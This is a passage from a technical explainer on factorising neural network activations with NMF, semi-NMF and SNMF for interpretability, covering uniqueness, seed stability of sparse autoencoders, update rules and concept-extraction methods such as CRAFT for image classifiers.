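w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ = w₁(h₁ + 0.5h₂) + (w₂ − 0.5w₁)h₂

The new coefficients are still non-negative. In the opening example, the code feature changes from (0, 1, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5, 1), and the French coefficients change from (2, 0, 1) to (2, 1.5, 1.5). Input 2, which is pure code, now appears to contain a lot of French. Ordinary NMF does not allow this replacement because the new code feature has a negative entry. Semi-NMF does, and any positive multiplier would work in place of 0.5, so without further constraints a semi-NMF with two or more features is never unique. Even a pure input for each feature, as in this example, does not make it unique.

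A limit on the number of neurons per feature can exclude such replacements. If w₁ and w₂ each use 20 neurons and share none, w₂ − 0.5w₁ uses 40, so a limit of 20 rules it out. If all k features use separate groups of exactly L neurons and X has rank k, the factorisation is unique under a limit of L, because any mixture of two or more features has at least 2L non-zero entries. However, separate groups mean that no neuron can be polysemantic. The limit also has to be tight, since a limit of 40 would allow w₂ − 0.5w₁.

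The limit can fail to make the factorisation unique when features share neurons. The features in the opening example use two neurons each and share neuron 2. Subtracting the French feature from the code feature gives (−1, 0, 1), which also uses two neurons because the weights on neuron 2 cancel. The fit is still exact if the French coefficients become (2, 3, 2) and the code coefficients stay the same. The data therefore have two different factorisations with two neurons per feature, so sparsity can't be used to choose between them.

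Larger features are less vulnerable to this, because many weights have to cancel at once. Two features of 100 neurons each that share 60 cover 140 neurons in total. Subtracting a multiple of one from the other stays within a limit of 100 neurons only if at least 40 of the shared weights cancel, which requires the ratio between the two features' weights to be the same at all of those neurons. This may be rare, but mixtures of three or more features provide other ways to stay within the limit.

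This motivates the winner-take-all constraint in SNMF, the method that Shafran and colleagues apply to language models, but it does not prove that SNMF's features are unique. None of the theorems above covers SNMF. Cohen and Gillis's theorem allows negative entries, but it limits the number of features per input, or per neuron if rows and columns are swapped, while SNMF limits the number of neurons per feature. Abdolali and Gillis's results need each column of H to sum to 1. In ordinary NMF, rescaling the inputs always achieves this, but Fu and colleagues point out that the rescaling fails when W has negative entries. For a language model, we would have to assume that the features add up to the same total for every token.

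### Do repeated runs give the same features?

The fit is never exact on real activations, and researchers can rarely check the conditions for uniqueness. They therefore run the same method several times from different random starting points and compare the features. The result depends on the algorithm as well as on whether the factorisation is unique. Runs can stop at different poor solutions even if the best solution is unique, or agree because they share a bias.

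The most detailed study of this kind, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), compares two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed for the initial weights differed. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which plays the role of a column of W. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones), once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

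Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger SAEs overlapped less. TopK SAEs, which apply winner-take-all selection to each input, were less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies had found an overlap of over 90 per cent for smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2.

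An interpretable feature can appear in one SAE and be missing from the next run. Paulo and Belrose generated a written explanation for each feature and scored how well it predicted where the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, although its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

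Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each SAE feature was to have a similar counterpart when training was repeated with a new seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but groups of them spanned similar subspaces from run to run. This is a small-scale version of the ambiguity of the matrix Q, since the data determine the space a group of features spans but not the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a synthetic model with known features.

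Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared SAEs directly with variants of NMF in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). They used activations from DINOv2, an image model, with 2,000 features, and ran each method four times with different seeds. Stability is the average cosine similarity after the best pairing. The table also gives the share of variance that each method explained and the results of a separate test with known objects, described below:

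| Method | Stability | Variance explained | Accuracy on known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 83.0% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 76.5% |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% | 80.5% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 81.4% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% | 80.1% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 94.5% |

Convex NMF builds each feature as a weighted average of real inputs. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE does the same with 32,000 typical inputs, and its relaxed version allows small deviations. In the cone picture, this keeps the features within or close to the data, which excludes replacements like w₂ − 0.5w₁ that lie outside. A JumpReLU SAE sets activations below a threshold to zero.

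Semi-NMF was far more stable than the ordinary SAEs, but it also explained much less of the variance. Part of its stability may come from its features resembling each other. About 19 per cent of the total squared length of its features lay along a single direction, compared with 0.7 per cent for the TopK SAE. Features that point in similar directions have a fairly high similarity even when paired at random. The result also does not carry over to SNMF, because this version of semi-NMF used an L1 penalty for sparsity and did not limit the number of neurons per feature.

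The test with known objects shows why stability is not enough. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages. Each collage contained four objects from a pool of 9 to 20, and they gave every method as many features as there were objects in the pool. The score is how often the best single feature correctly indicates whether an object is present. Always answering "absent" would score between 56 and 80 per cent, depending on the size of the pool, and most of the methods did only modestly better. Convex NMF had the highest stability in the table and the lowest accuracy.

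## How are activations with negative values factorised?

Whether a layer's activations can be negative depends mainly on its activation function. ReLU never outputs negative values, so ordinary NMF works unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output can fall to about −0.17. Many newer language models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, have gated MLP layers, in which each activation is the product of two numbers. One is the output of a function like GELU, but the other is just a weighted sum of residual stream entries, so the product can be a large negative number. The residual stream entries themselves can also be negative.

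For each neuron i, an MLP layer adds the activation aᵢ times the output vector vᵢ to the residual stream, so an activation of −3 changes the stream as much as an activation of 3 in the same neuron, but in the opposite direction.

Take three neurons from a gated layer and three tokens, the last of which occurs both in French and in text about programming:

| | "bonjour" | "return" | "code" |
|---|---|---|---|
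| Neuron 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Two features produce this table exactly. The French feature is (2, −1, 0), with coefficients 3, 0 and 1 for the three tokens. The programming feature is (0, 1, 2), with coefficients 0, 2 and 1.

### Removing the negative entries first

The simplest way to apply ordinary NMF is to set all negative activations to zero. Ecco, a software library for examining transformers, does this for GPT-2 in its *NMF* module. Each change is small because GELU outputs are never far below zero, but many small changes can add up. If 2,000 neurons are at −0.1, the sum of their squared activations equals that of one neuron at about 4.5. The loss can be much greater in a gated layer. In the table, neuron 2 would appear inactive on "bonjour", although it is half as active there as neuron 1.

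One could instead make every entry non-negative by adding a large enough constant to the whole table. This keeps the differences between activations but makes every zero positive, and ordinary NMF relies on those zeros to produce sparse parts. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) tested this shift on the Wave dataset in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, the paper that introduced semi-NMF. They grouped the data points by their largest coefficient and compared the groups with the known classes. Semi-NMF put 59 per cent of the points in the right class on the original data and 50 per cent after the shift.

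Splitting each neuron into two rows loses no information. One row holds the positive part of the activation and the other holds the size of the negative part, so neuron 2 becomes (0, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 0). This doubles the height of the table, and features that push a neuron in opposite directions can no longer cancel. On "code", the French feature lowers neuron 2 by 1 and the programming feature raises it by 1, which leaves it at zero. In the split table these contributions fall in different rows, so the two features predict a 1 in each row where the data have a 0. An exact factorisation of the split table needs three features. The method also allows a feature to have weight on both halves of a neuron, although a neuron cannot be positive and negative at once.

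Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing of this kind may distort the activations.

### What semi-NMF gains and gives up

Semi-NMF factorises X without changing its negative values. H is still non-negative, so an input cannot contain a negative amount of a feature. The French and programming features above give an exact semi-NMF of the table.

The drawback is that contributions can cancel again. Neuron 2 has zero activation on "code", although both features present in that token involve it. Guo and Zhang (2017) make the same objection in *Sparse Deep Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, arguing that signed features are hard to see as parts of a whole because they offset each other when they combine.

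The constraint on H is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a factorisation with no sign constraints describes the data with two features, u₁ and u₂, and some input has coefficients 2 and −1. If we add a third feature equal to −(u₁ + u₂), the same input can be written with coefficients 3, 0 and 1. This works for every input and any number of features, so semi-NMF with k features can always fit the data at least as well as an unrestricted factorisation with k − 1. In a small example by Ding and colleagues, with five rows, seven columns and k = 2, semi-NMF had an error of 0.27944, while the lowest possible error without sign constraints was 0.27940.

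A good fit from semi-NMF is therefore very little evidence that the data consist of additive parts.

### Updating W and H

With H fixed and W free to take any sign, the best W is an ordinary least-squares solution. The slope of the squared error with respect to W is 2(WHHᵀ − XHᵀ), and setting it to zero gives

W = XHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹

Each row of W comes from regressing one neuron's activations on the coefficients of the k features. The matrix to invert, HHᵀ, has only k rows and columns, so this step takes little computation even for a layer with many neurons. If some rows of H are redundant and HHᵀ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse is used instead.

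The update for H has to keep every entry non-negative. With W fixed, the slopes of ½‖X − WH‖² are the entries of WᵀWH − WᵀX. Lee and Seung's update multiplies each coefficient by the ratio of the second term to the first, which works when neither can be negative. Here both can be, and a negative ratio would flip the sign of a coefficient. Ding and colleagues therefore write a matrix A as A⁺ − A⁻, where

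A⁺ = (|A| + A)/2 and A⁻ = (|A| − A)/2

A⁺ keeps the positive entries of A, and A⁻ holds the sizes of the negative ones. The slope then becomes a difference of two non-negative quantities, P − N, with

P = (WᵀW)⁺H + (WᵀX)⁻

N = (WᵀW)⁻H + (WᵀX)⁺

and the update is

H_aj ← H_aj × √(N_aj / P_aj)

A coefficient grows when N is larger than P, because the slope is then negative and a larger coefficient would reduce the error. It stays the same when N and P are equal.

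The square root comes from the proof that the error never rises. As in Lee and Seung's proof, the update minimises an auxiliary function G, built at the current coefficients h′. Ding and colleagues bound the terms with a plus sign using h ≤ (h² + h′²)/(2h′) and a similar inequality for products of coefficients. For the terms with a minus sign they use z ≥ 1 + log z. For one input, this gives

G(h) = Σ_a [P_a h_a²/(2h′_a) − N_a h′_a log h_a] + constant

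with P and N computed at h′. The slope of G is zero where P_a h_a/h′_a = N_a h′_a/h_a, so h_a² = h′_a² N_a/P_a.

For "bonjour", with activations (6, −3, 0) and both coefficients starting at 1, N is (16, 1) and P is (5, 8). Two updates move the coefficients to (1.79, 0.35) and then (2.34, 0.22), towards the correct values of (3, 0). The squared error falls from 29 to 8.8 and then 2.7.

The square root also makes the steps smaller. On the non-negative input (2, 2, 0) from the opening example, Lee and Seung's update moved the coefficients from (1, 1) to (1.33, 0.67), while this one moves them only to (1.15, 0.82). Zero locking also remains. Ding and colleagues show that wherever the updates settle, each coefficient is either zero or at a value where the error's slope with respect to it is zero, but they do not check whether raising a zero coefficient would reduce the error.

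### Clustering and convex NMF

Ding and colleagues derived semi-NMF by loosening k-means, which allows each input only one non-zero coefficient, which must be 1. Semi-NMF lets the coefficients, which are the entries of H, be any non-negative numbers, so an input can belong to several clusters to different degrees. Semi-NMF matched known classes better than k-means on all seven of their datasets. On 1,367 computer log messages in nine categories, its accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for k-means. But between 82 and almost 100 per cent of the entries of H were non-zero, so semi-NMF alone does not give a short description of an input.

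The features can also lie far from any real input. Convex NMF, from the same paper, prevents this by requiring each feature to be a weighted average of inputs, W = XC, where C is non-negative and each of its columns sums to 1. Both C and H tend to be sparse. On the same seven datasets, only 49 to 64 per cent of the entries of H were non-zero. In the example with five rows and seven columns, the features of convex NMF almost coincided with the k-means averages, while those of semi-NMF were much further away. The error was 0.309 for convex NMF and 0.279 for semi-NMF. The algorithm uses the matrix XᵀX, which has a row and a column for every input, so 100,000 tokens would require ten billion entries.

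### SNMF step by step

Shafran and colleagues presented SNMF, their sparse version of semi-NMF for MLP layers, in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. They had first posted it in June 2025 under the title *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. The algorithm combines the updates above with winner-take-all selection:

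1. Run a set of texts through the model and record the MLP activations of every token in X. In a gated layer, these are the values after gating, which the output vectors multiply.
2. Fill H with random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Compute W by least squares.
4. In each column of W, keep the 1 per cent of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
5. Update H with the square-root rule, using the sparse W.
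6. Rescale each row of H to length 1, and multiply the matching column of W by the row's old length.
7. Return to step 3 until the factors converge.

Selecting by absolute value matters because a strongly negative weight is as informative as a strongly positive one. One per cent of a layer is 143 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 92 in Gemma 2 2B. Shafran and colleagues kept 5 per cent, or about 154 neurons, for GPT-2 Small, which has only 3,072 per layer.

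Their description is inconsistent in two places. The main text draws W from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and H from a normal distribution, while the appendix has them the other way round. Only the appendix can be right, because about half of all normal draws are negative and H has to start non-negative. (If the algorithm updates W first, as above, the starting values of W do not matter at all.)

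The other problem is in step 6, which the appendix describes as scaling each column of H to length 1 and adjusting the corresponding column of W to keep their product the same. But the columns of H belong to tokens and the columns of W belong to features, so they don't correspond. The product stays the same only if the scaling applies to the rows of H. Scaling the rows is harmless because it changes all the weights in a feature by the same factor, so it cannot affect which neurons win. Scaling the columns would remove information about how strongly each token activates the layer.

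Because the algorithm cuts W after a full least-squares step, the loop as a whole has no guarantee of descent.

In tests by Shafran and colleagues, the algorithm took 1,484 iterations on average when started from a k-means clustering, 2,474 from a start based on the singular value decomposition (SVD), and 3,325 from random numbers. K-means therefore saved more than half of the iterations on average compared with a random start, but the counts varied widely, so it does not save that much in every run. These counts do not show which start leads to better features. Ding and colleagues needed only about 100 iterations for ordinary semi-NMF on their own data. They also started from k-means, and added 0.2 to every entry of H so that no coefficient would start at zero and stay there.

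The main experiments used a small training set. Shafran and colleagues chose 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of sparse-autoencoder features, and used GPT-4o-mini to write ten sentences for each. If a sentence has 20 tokens, X has about 4,000 columns, and k = 400 gives one feature for every ten tokens. Some features may therefore describe individual sentences more than anything general about the layer.

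### Reading a feature

An SNMF feature can be interpreted from the neurons it involves, the tokens that contain it, and what it adds to the residual stream.

In the three-neuron example, the French column of W is (2, −1, 0), so the feature raises neuron 1, lowers neuron 2 and does not change neuron 3. The French row of H is (3, 0, 1), so its strongest token is "bonjour", followed by "code". With real data, one would list the row's top tokens in context and look for what they have in common. Shafran and colleagues gave this task to GPT-4o-mini. Because each row of H has length 1 after rescaling, its entries show which tokens contain the feature most strongly. To compare two features within one token, one must first multiply each coefficient by the length of its feature.

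The effect on the residual stream follows from the layer's own weights. If V is the output matrix, whose columns are the output vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, a feature w adds

f = Vw = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

for each unit of its coefficient. Suppose the residual stream has just two directions, one that makes French words more likely and one that does the same for programming terms. Let the output vectors be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1, 1) and v₃ = (0, 1). The French feature then adds

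2v₁ − v₂ = (2, 0) − (−1, 1) = (3, −1)

The feature promotes French and suppresses programming terms. Neuron 2 alone does the reverse, and the feature uses it with a negative sign. On "bonjour", where the coefficient is 3, the layer adds (9, −3). Setting the negative activation to zero beforehand would have given (6, 0), with a third less push towards French and no suppression of programming terms.

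In a real model the residual stream has thousands of entries without individual meanings. To interpret f, Shafran and colleagues multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses at the end to turn the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The highest and lowest scores show which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. They use these lists to describe features in later layers, and the top input tokens for features in early ones. Barez and colleagues explain the risk of applying the unembedding matrix to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. The later layers still have to process the vector, and its format may differ from that of the final vectors the matrix normally multiplies. The resulting tokens show what one can recover from the vector, not necessarily how the model uses it.

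### Choosing the number of features

The lowest possible error never rises as k increases, so error alone cannot determine which k to choose, but it can show where extra features stop helping. An SVD gives the lowest error of any factorisation with k features. The argument with the extra feature shows that the best semi-NMF with k features has an error between those of the SVD with k and with k − 1. A single SVD therefore gives almost the whole curve of error against k before running semi-NMF. If SNMF has a much higher error than the SVD for the same k, the cause is either the limit on neurons or a poor solution, and adding features may not be the best remedy.

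Another way to choose k is to hide some entries of X, fit the factors to the rest and check how well WH predicts the hidden ones. *Fast And Versatile NMF*, a guide to software for ordinary NMF, uses this method. As k increases, the error on the hidden entries usually falls at first because the factors capture more real patterns, then rises because they start to fit noise. The hidden entries should be scattered across the table, because hiding a whole column leaves no data for estimating its coefficients.

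For a language model, the effect on its predictions matters more than the squared error. Barez and colleagues recommend a measure called loss recovery, which involves replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction, WH, and running the rest of the model. Suppose the model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with the layer's activations set to zero and 3.4 with WH in their place. The reconstruction then recovers (5.0 − 3.4)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 80 per cent, of the layer's contribution. Comparing this share across several values of k shows whether additional features preserve anything that affects the model's predictions.

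Shafran and colleagues tried setting k, the number of features, to 100, 200, 300 and 400. Larger values usually gave features that separated related from unrelated text more cleanly, but at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B they made the separation worse. Shafran and colleagues suggest that k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. They did not go beyond 500 features and left scaling to thousands for future work. Since no value of k is clearly correct, a finding is more convincing if it holds for several. Barez and colleagues measure sensitivity to k as the difference between the best and worst result divided by the average, so scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for three values of k would give 0.5.

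### Describing new inputs

Once W is fixed, encoding a new token only requires computing a new column of H. One can start from positive coefficients and repeat the square-root update, or use any solver for non-negative least squares. This problem is convex, and its solution is unique if the features are linearly independent. A large remaining error means that the token contains something the learned features cannot express, which is likely to happen often when the training text covers only a few concepts.

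Shafran and colleagues use a quicker method in their tests. They compute the cosine similarity between the token's activations and each feature, which puts SNMF and sparse autoencoders on the same scale. But this scores each feature separately, ignoring any overlap between features. In the opening example, with features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the purely French input (2, 2, 0) has a similarity of 0.5 to the code feature because both include neuron 2, even though the input's coefficient for that feature is zero. Features that share many neurons therefore tend to score highly together, even when fitting them jointly would show that only one is present.

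## What has factorisation shown about image networks?

Much of the early work on factorising activations used convolutional networks, which apply the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position of an image. A layer's output is a grid with one activation per channel at each position. Researchers flatten this grid into an activation matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each position. A 14 by 14 grid with 512 channels becomes a matrix with 512 rows and 196 columns. Most of these networks use ReLU, so ordinary NMF applies.

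Each column of W is a pattern over channels, and each row of H gives the strength of that pattern at every position. Reshaping a row of H into a 14 by 14 grid produces a heat map that can be enlarged and laid over the image.

### One image at a time

Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann (2017), in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, factorised the last convolutional layer of VGG19, an image classifier, separately for each image. They imposed sparsity through elastic NMF, which adds L1 and squared penalties on both factors:

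½‖X − WH‖² + γλ(Σ W_ia + Σ H_aj) + ½γ(1 − λ)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

Here γ sets the strength of the penalties and λ sets the balance between the two kinds. Penalising both factors also prevents the penalty from being made arbitrarily small by shrinking one factor and enlarging the other. Kolouri and colleagues chose k to capture 95 per cent of the variation, which required seven features per image for a set of driving-related photographs and five for a set of cars. The heat maps formed compact blobs, although no term in the objective favours features that cover neighbouring positions.

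A feature from one image has no counterpart in the next, so the researchers cut out the region under each blob, recorded its average activations at several layers, and clustered the regions from all the images. The clusters included car wheels, bicycle wheels, legs and hats, none of which had labels in the data. The researchers then counted how often each cluster occurred in an image and gave these counts to the final classifier along with its usual inputs. VGG19's accuracy rose from 85.2 to 91.5 per cent on the driving images and from 62.5 to 73.2 per cent on the car images. Three ResNets, a deeper kind of network, gained less than one percentage point on the driving images.

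The clusters evidently carry information about the class, but VGG19 may not have relied on them. The classifier improved when it received the counts, which suggests that it had not been making full use of that information.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, also factorised activations one image at a time, using NMF without a sparsity term on GoogLeNet. They were designing visual interfaces and wanted to replace tens of thousands of neurons with a few groups that a person could understand. The non-negativity constraint made the groups less efficient at representing the activations, but in their experience the groups seemed more independent and meaningful. They gave no measurements to support this.

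They also pointed out that one can factorise tables other than the activations. For example, factorising the attributions, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to the network's output, summarises what caused that output rather than what the network detected.

### Many images in one table

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) puts the positions of many images side by side in one table, so that all the images share the same W. Each feature then gives a heat map for every image, and the maps mark regions that the network represents similarly. The paper uses plain NMF with multiplicative updates and no sparsity term. Kolouri and colleagues had applied NMF to the activations of a pre-trained network a year earlier, though Collins and colleagues believed they were the first to do so.

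As k, the number of features, increased, the features split into smaller parts. On photographs of a gymnast, a single feature covered most of her body. With two features, the method separated her midsection from her limbs, and with three it separated her arms from her legs. The fourth feature picked out the beam. The method also found parts of the Taj Mahal from only five photographs, though the network had not learned it as a class.

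To measure this, they compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of parts. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. With k = 4, scores for photographs of elephants ranged from 58 per cent for a feature covering the torso, back and head to 16 per cent for the legs. The low scores are partly due to Collins and colleagues marking the strongest quarter of positions for each feature, which means a part that fills 5 per cent of the pixels could never score above 20 per cent.

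On a standard test of finding the object common to a set of images, a single feature with refined outlines located the object in 43.5 per cent of cases, compared with 42.0 per cent for the best earlier method. On tests of finding parts of objects, the refined features scored 45.2 per cent for cows' heads and 31.1 per cent for horses' heads, while a model trained on labelled parts scored 41.6 and 47.2 per cent. Features from ResNet-101 matched the parts clearly less well than those from the VGG networks.

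These scores measure agreement with parts that people can name. They don't measure whether the classifier needs the parts to recognise a cow.

### From features to class scores

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) connected the features to the network's decisions. It built on ACE, a 2019 method by Ghorbani and colleagues that cuts images into segments and clusters the segments' activations. Zhang and colleagues replaced the clustering with plain NMF on the last convolutional layer, using images of one class at a time. They could then run the rest of the network on the reconstruction WH and measure how much its predictions changed.

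In a ResNet, the rest of the network is very simple. It averages each channel over all positions and takes a weighted sum. If c holds the weights for a class, w_a is feature a, h̄_a is its average coefficient over the image, and ē is the average of what the factorisation missed, then

class score = Σ_a h̄_a (cᵀw_a) + cᵀē + constant

Each feature's contribution is therefore exact. A feature with an average coefficient of 2 and a weight cᵀw_a of 1.5 adds 3 to the score.

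Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50 features per class on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on 200 bird species. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of features grew, and clustering was worst. With 30 or more features, classifying directly from the NMF or PCA reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent.

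They also ran a study with 157 people. Each participant saw an image with one highlighted region and chose which of five concepts it belonged to, with example images for each concept. Guessing would give 20 per cent, and the analysis left out anyone who scored below that. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Network and data | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
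| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, but its lead over clustering was significant only for Inception-V3. Preserving predictions is therefore a stronger reason to choose NMF over clustering than being easier to understand.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had understood. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, participants reported 78 per cent confidence whether they saw PCA or NMF concepts, but they were right 38 per cent of the time with PCA and 74 per cent with NMF.

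### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, developed this approach into a fuller method, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. It explains one class at a time:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut crops out of them and enlarge each crop to the normal input size.
3. Run the crops through the network up to a late layer with ReLU activations, and average each channel over all positions. Each crop becomes one column of X.
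4. Factorise X with plain NMF. Fel and colleagues used 25 features.
5. To describe a new image, keep W fixed and find the coefficients by non-negative least squares.

The crops with the largest coefficients for a feature show what that feature responds to. Using crops avoids a problem with ACE, which fills the area around each segment with a constant colour that the network may react to.

Fel and colleagues argue that averaging over positions also makes concepts independent of location, whereas Zhang's method would treat grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. The factorisation does not imply this difference, because Zhang and colleagues also use one W for all positions, and shuffling the columns of X leaves W unchanged. The two patches of grass would need separate features only if the network represented them differently.

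CRAFT has no sparsity penalty. Fel and colleagues expect non-negativity to make both factors sparse. The factorisation is not guaranteed to be unique, and they suggest explicit sparsity constraints as a possible remedy.

#### Splitting a concept

Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so a concept there may mix several things. CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops with the highest coefficients for such a concept, runs them through the network again up to an earlier layer, and factorises those activations. The new features are sub-concepts. (Researchers have since tried recursive factorisation on language models too.)

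Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people. Participants saw five crops and had to find the intruder, which came from a different concept of the same class. Experts succeeded 70.2 per cent of the time with the original concepts and 74.8 per cent with sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The other participants' success rate rose from 61.1 to 67.0 per cent (p = 0.043). In a second test, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. A crop should seem to fit better with a narrower group of similar images, so the intruder test is more informative, and it found only a small effect.

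#### Measuring importance

To estimate how much a concept matters, CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting class score and M_a the random multiplier for concept a, the concept's total Sobol index is

S_a = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except M_a)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every concept except a is fixed. If the score is 3M₁ + M₂, the indices of the two concepts are 0.9 and 0.1. If the score is the product M₁M₂, both indices are 4/7, because each includes the interaction as well as the concept's own effect.

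The index has no sign, so a concept that contributes −3 gets the same index as one that contributes 3. A high index can therefore belong to a concept that counts against the class.

#### Locating a concept in the image

Pooling over positions discards the location information that Deep Feature Factorization shows as simple heat maps. CRAFT recovers it by measuring how each pixel affects a concept's coefficient, which requires the derivative of the coefficients with respect to the activations. An iterative solver computes the coefficients, and differentiating through all of its steps would take a lot of computation. CRAFT instead uses implicit differentiation, which needs only the conditions that hold at the solution.

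For a fixed W, let W_S contain the features with positive coefficients. The slope of the error with respect to each of those coefficients is zero, so the coefficients are

h_S = (W_SᵀW_S)⁻¹W_Sᵀx

As long as a small change in x leaves the set S the same, the matrix in front of x is the derivative of the coefficients. In the opening example, the mixed input (1, 2, 1) has coefficients of 1 for both French and code, and the derivative of the French coefficient is (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). Raising neuron 3 by 0.3 therefore lowers the French coefficient by 0.1, because more of neuron 2's activity is now attributed to code. Multiplying by the network's derivatives gives the derivative of a coefficient with respect to the pixels, so most existing heat-map methods can be applied to a single concept.

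#### The astronaut and the shovel

A ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map showed which pixels mattered but not why. CRAFT found two influential concepts. One resembled dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels. The other, on the astronaut's legs, resembled ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. The network's training images probably included no spacesuits.

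This explanation is plausible, and one could test it by changing the trousers or the ground in the photograph and checking whether the network still ranks "shovel" first. Without such a test, we don't know whether the network is responding to ski trousers or to something else shared by the crops that people labelled "ski trousers", such as folds in thick fabric.

#### Can people predict the network better?

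Fel and colleagues also measured whether the explanations help people to predict what a network will do. Participants studied images with the network's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers on new images without explanations. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so 1 means no benefit:

| Task | Best heat-map method | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with heat maps |
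|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In the first two tasks, 32 participants used the full version of CRAFT, and 22 used it in the third. On huskies and wolves, where the network had a bias for people to discover, their average accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for people without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT helped, but hardly more than the best heat maps. On foxes, where the task was to understand complicated mistakes, it did not help. Participants averaged 52 per cent, which is close to guessing, while people without explanations averaged 60 per cent.

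The reported participant numbers cover only ACE and the two versions of CRAFT, so the people who saw no explanations and those who saw ordinary heat maps were apparently separate, earlier groups. Differences between the groups could explain the small lead over heat maps on leaves, but they matter little for a gap as large as the one on huskies.

In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that ordinary heat maps are enough to reveal biases in simple cases but help little in complex ones. He considers whether they fail because they show which parts of an image affect a network's output but not which features the network detects there. CRAFT identifies those features, though the fox task suggests that this is not always enough.

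### Does the network use the concepts that people recognise?

NMF finds patterns that reconstruct the activations well, but these patterns need not affect the network's decision. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a St Bernard on a lawn. A grass feature may be necessary to reconstruct the activations even if the network would recognise the dog without it. Someone who sees a clear grass concept could easily but mistakenly conclude that the network relies on grass.

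To test a ranking of concepts by estimated importance, researchers usually set the concepts' coefficients to zero in that order and measure how fast the class score falls. A better ranking makes it fall faster. The CRAFT experiments used 100,000 ImageNet images to compare Sobol indices with TCAV, an older measure based on the slope of the class score in the direction of a concept. Removing concepts in the Sobol order lowered the score faster. This was also true for concepts from PCA, which people in Zhang's study found hard to recognise, so a set of concepts can do well on this test whether or not people understand them.

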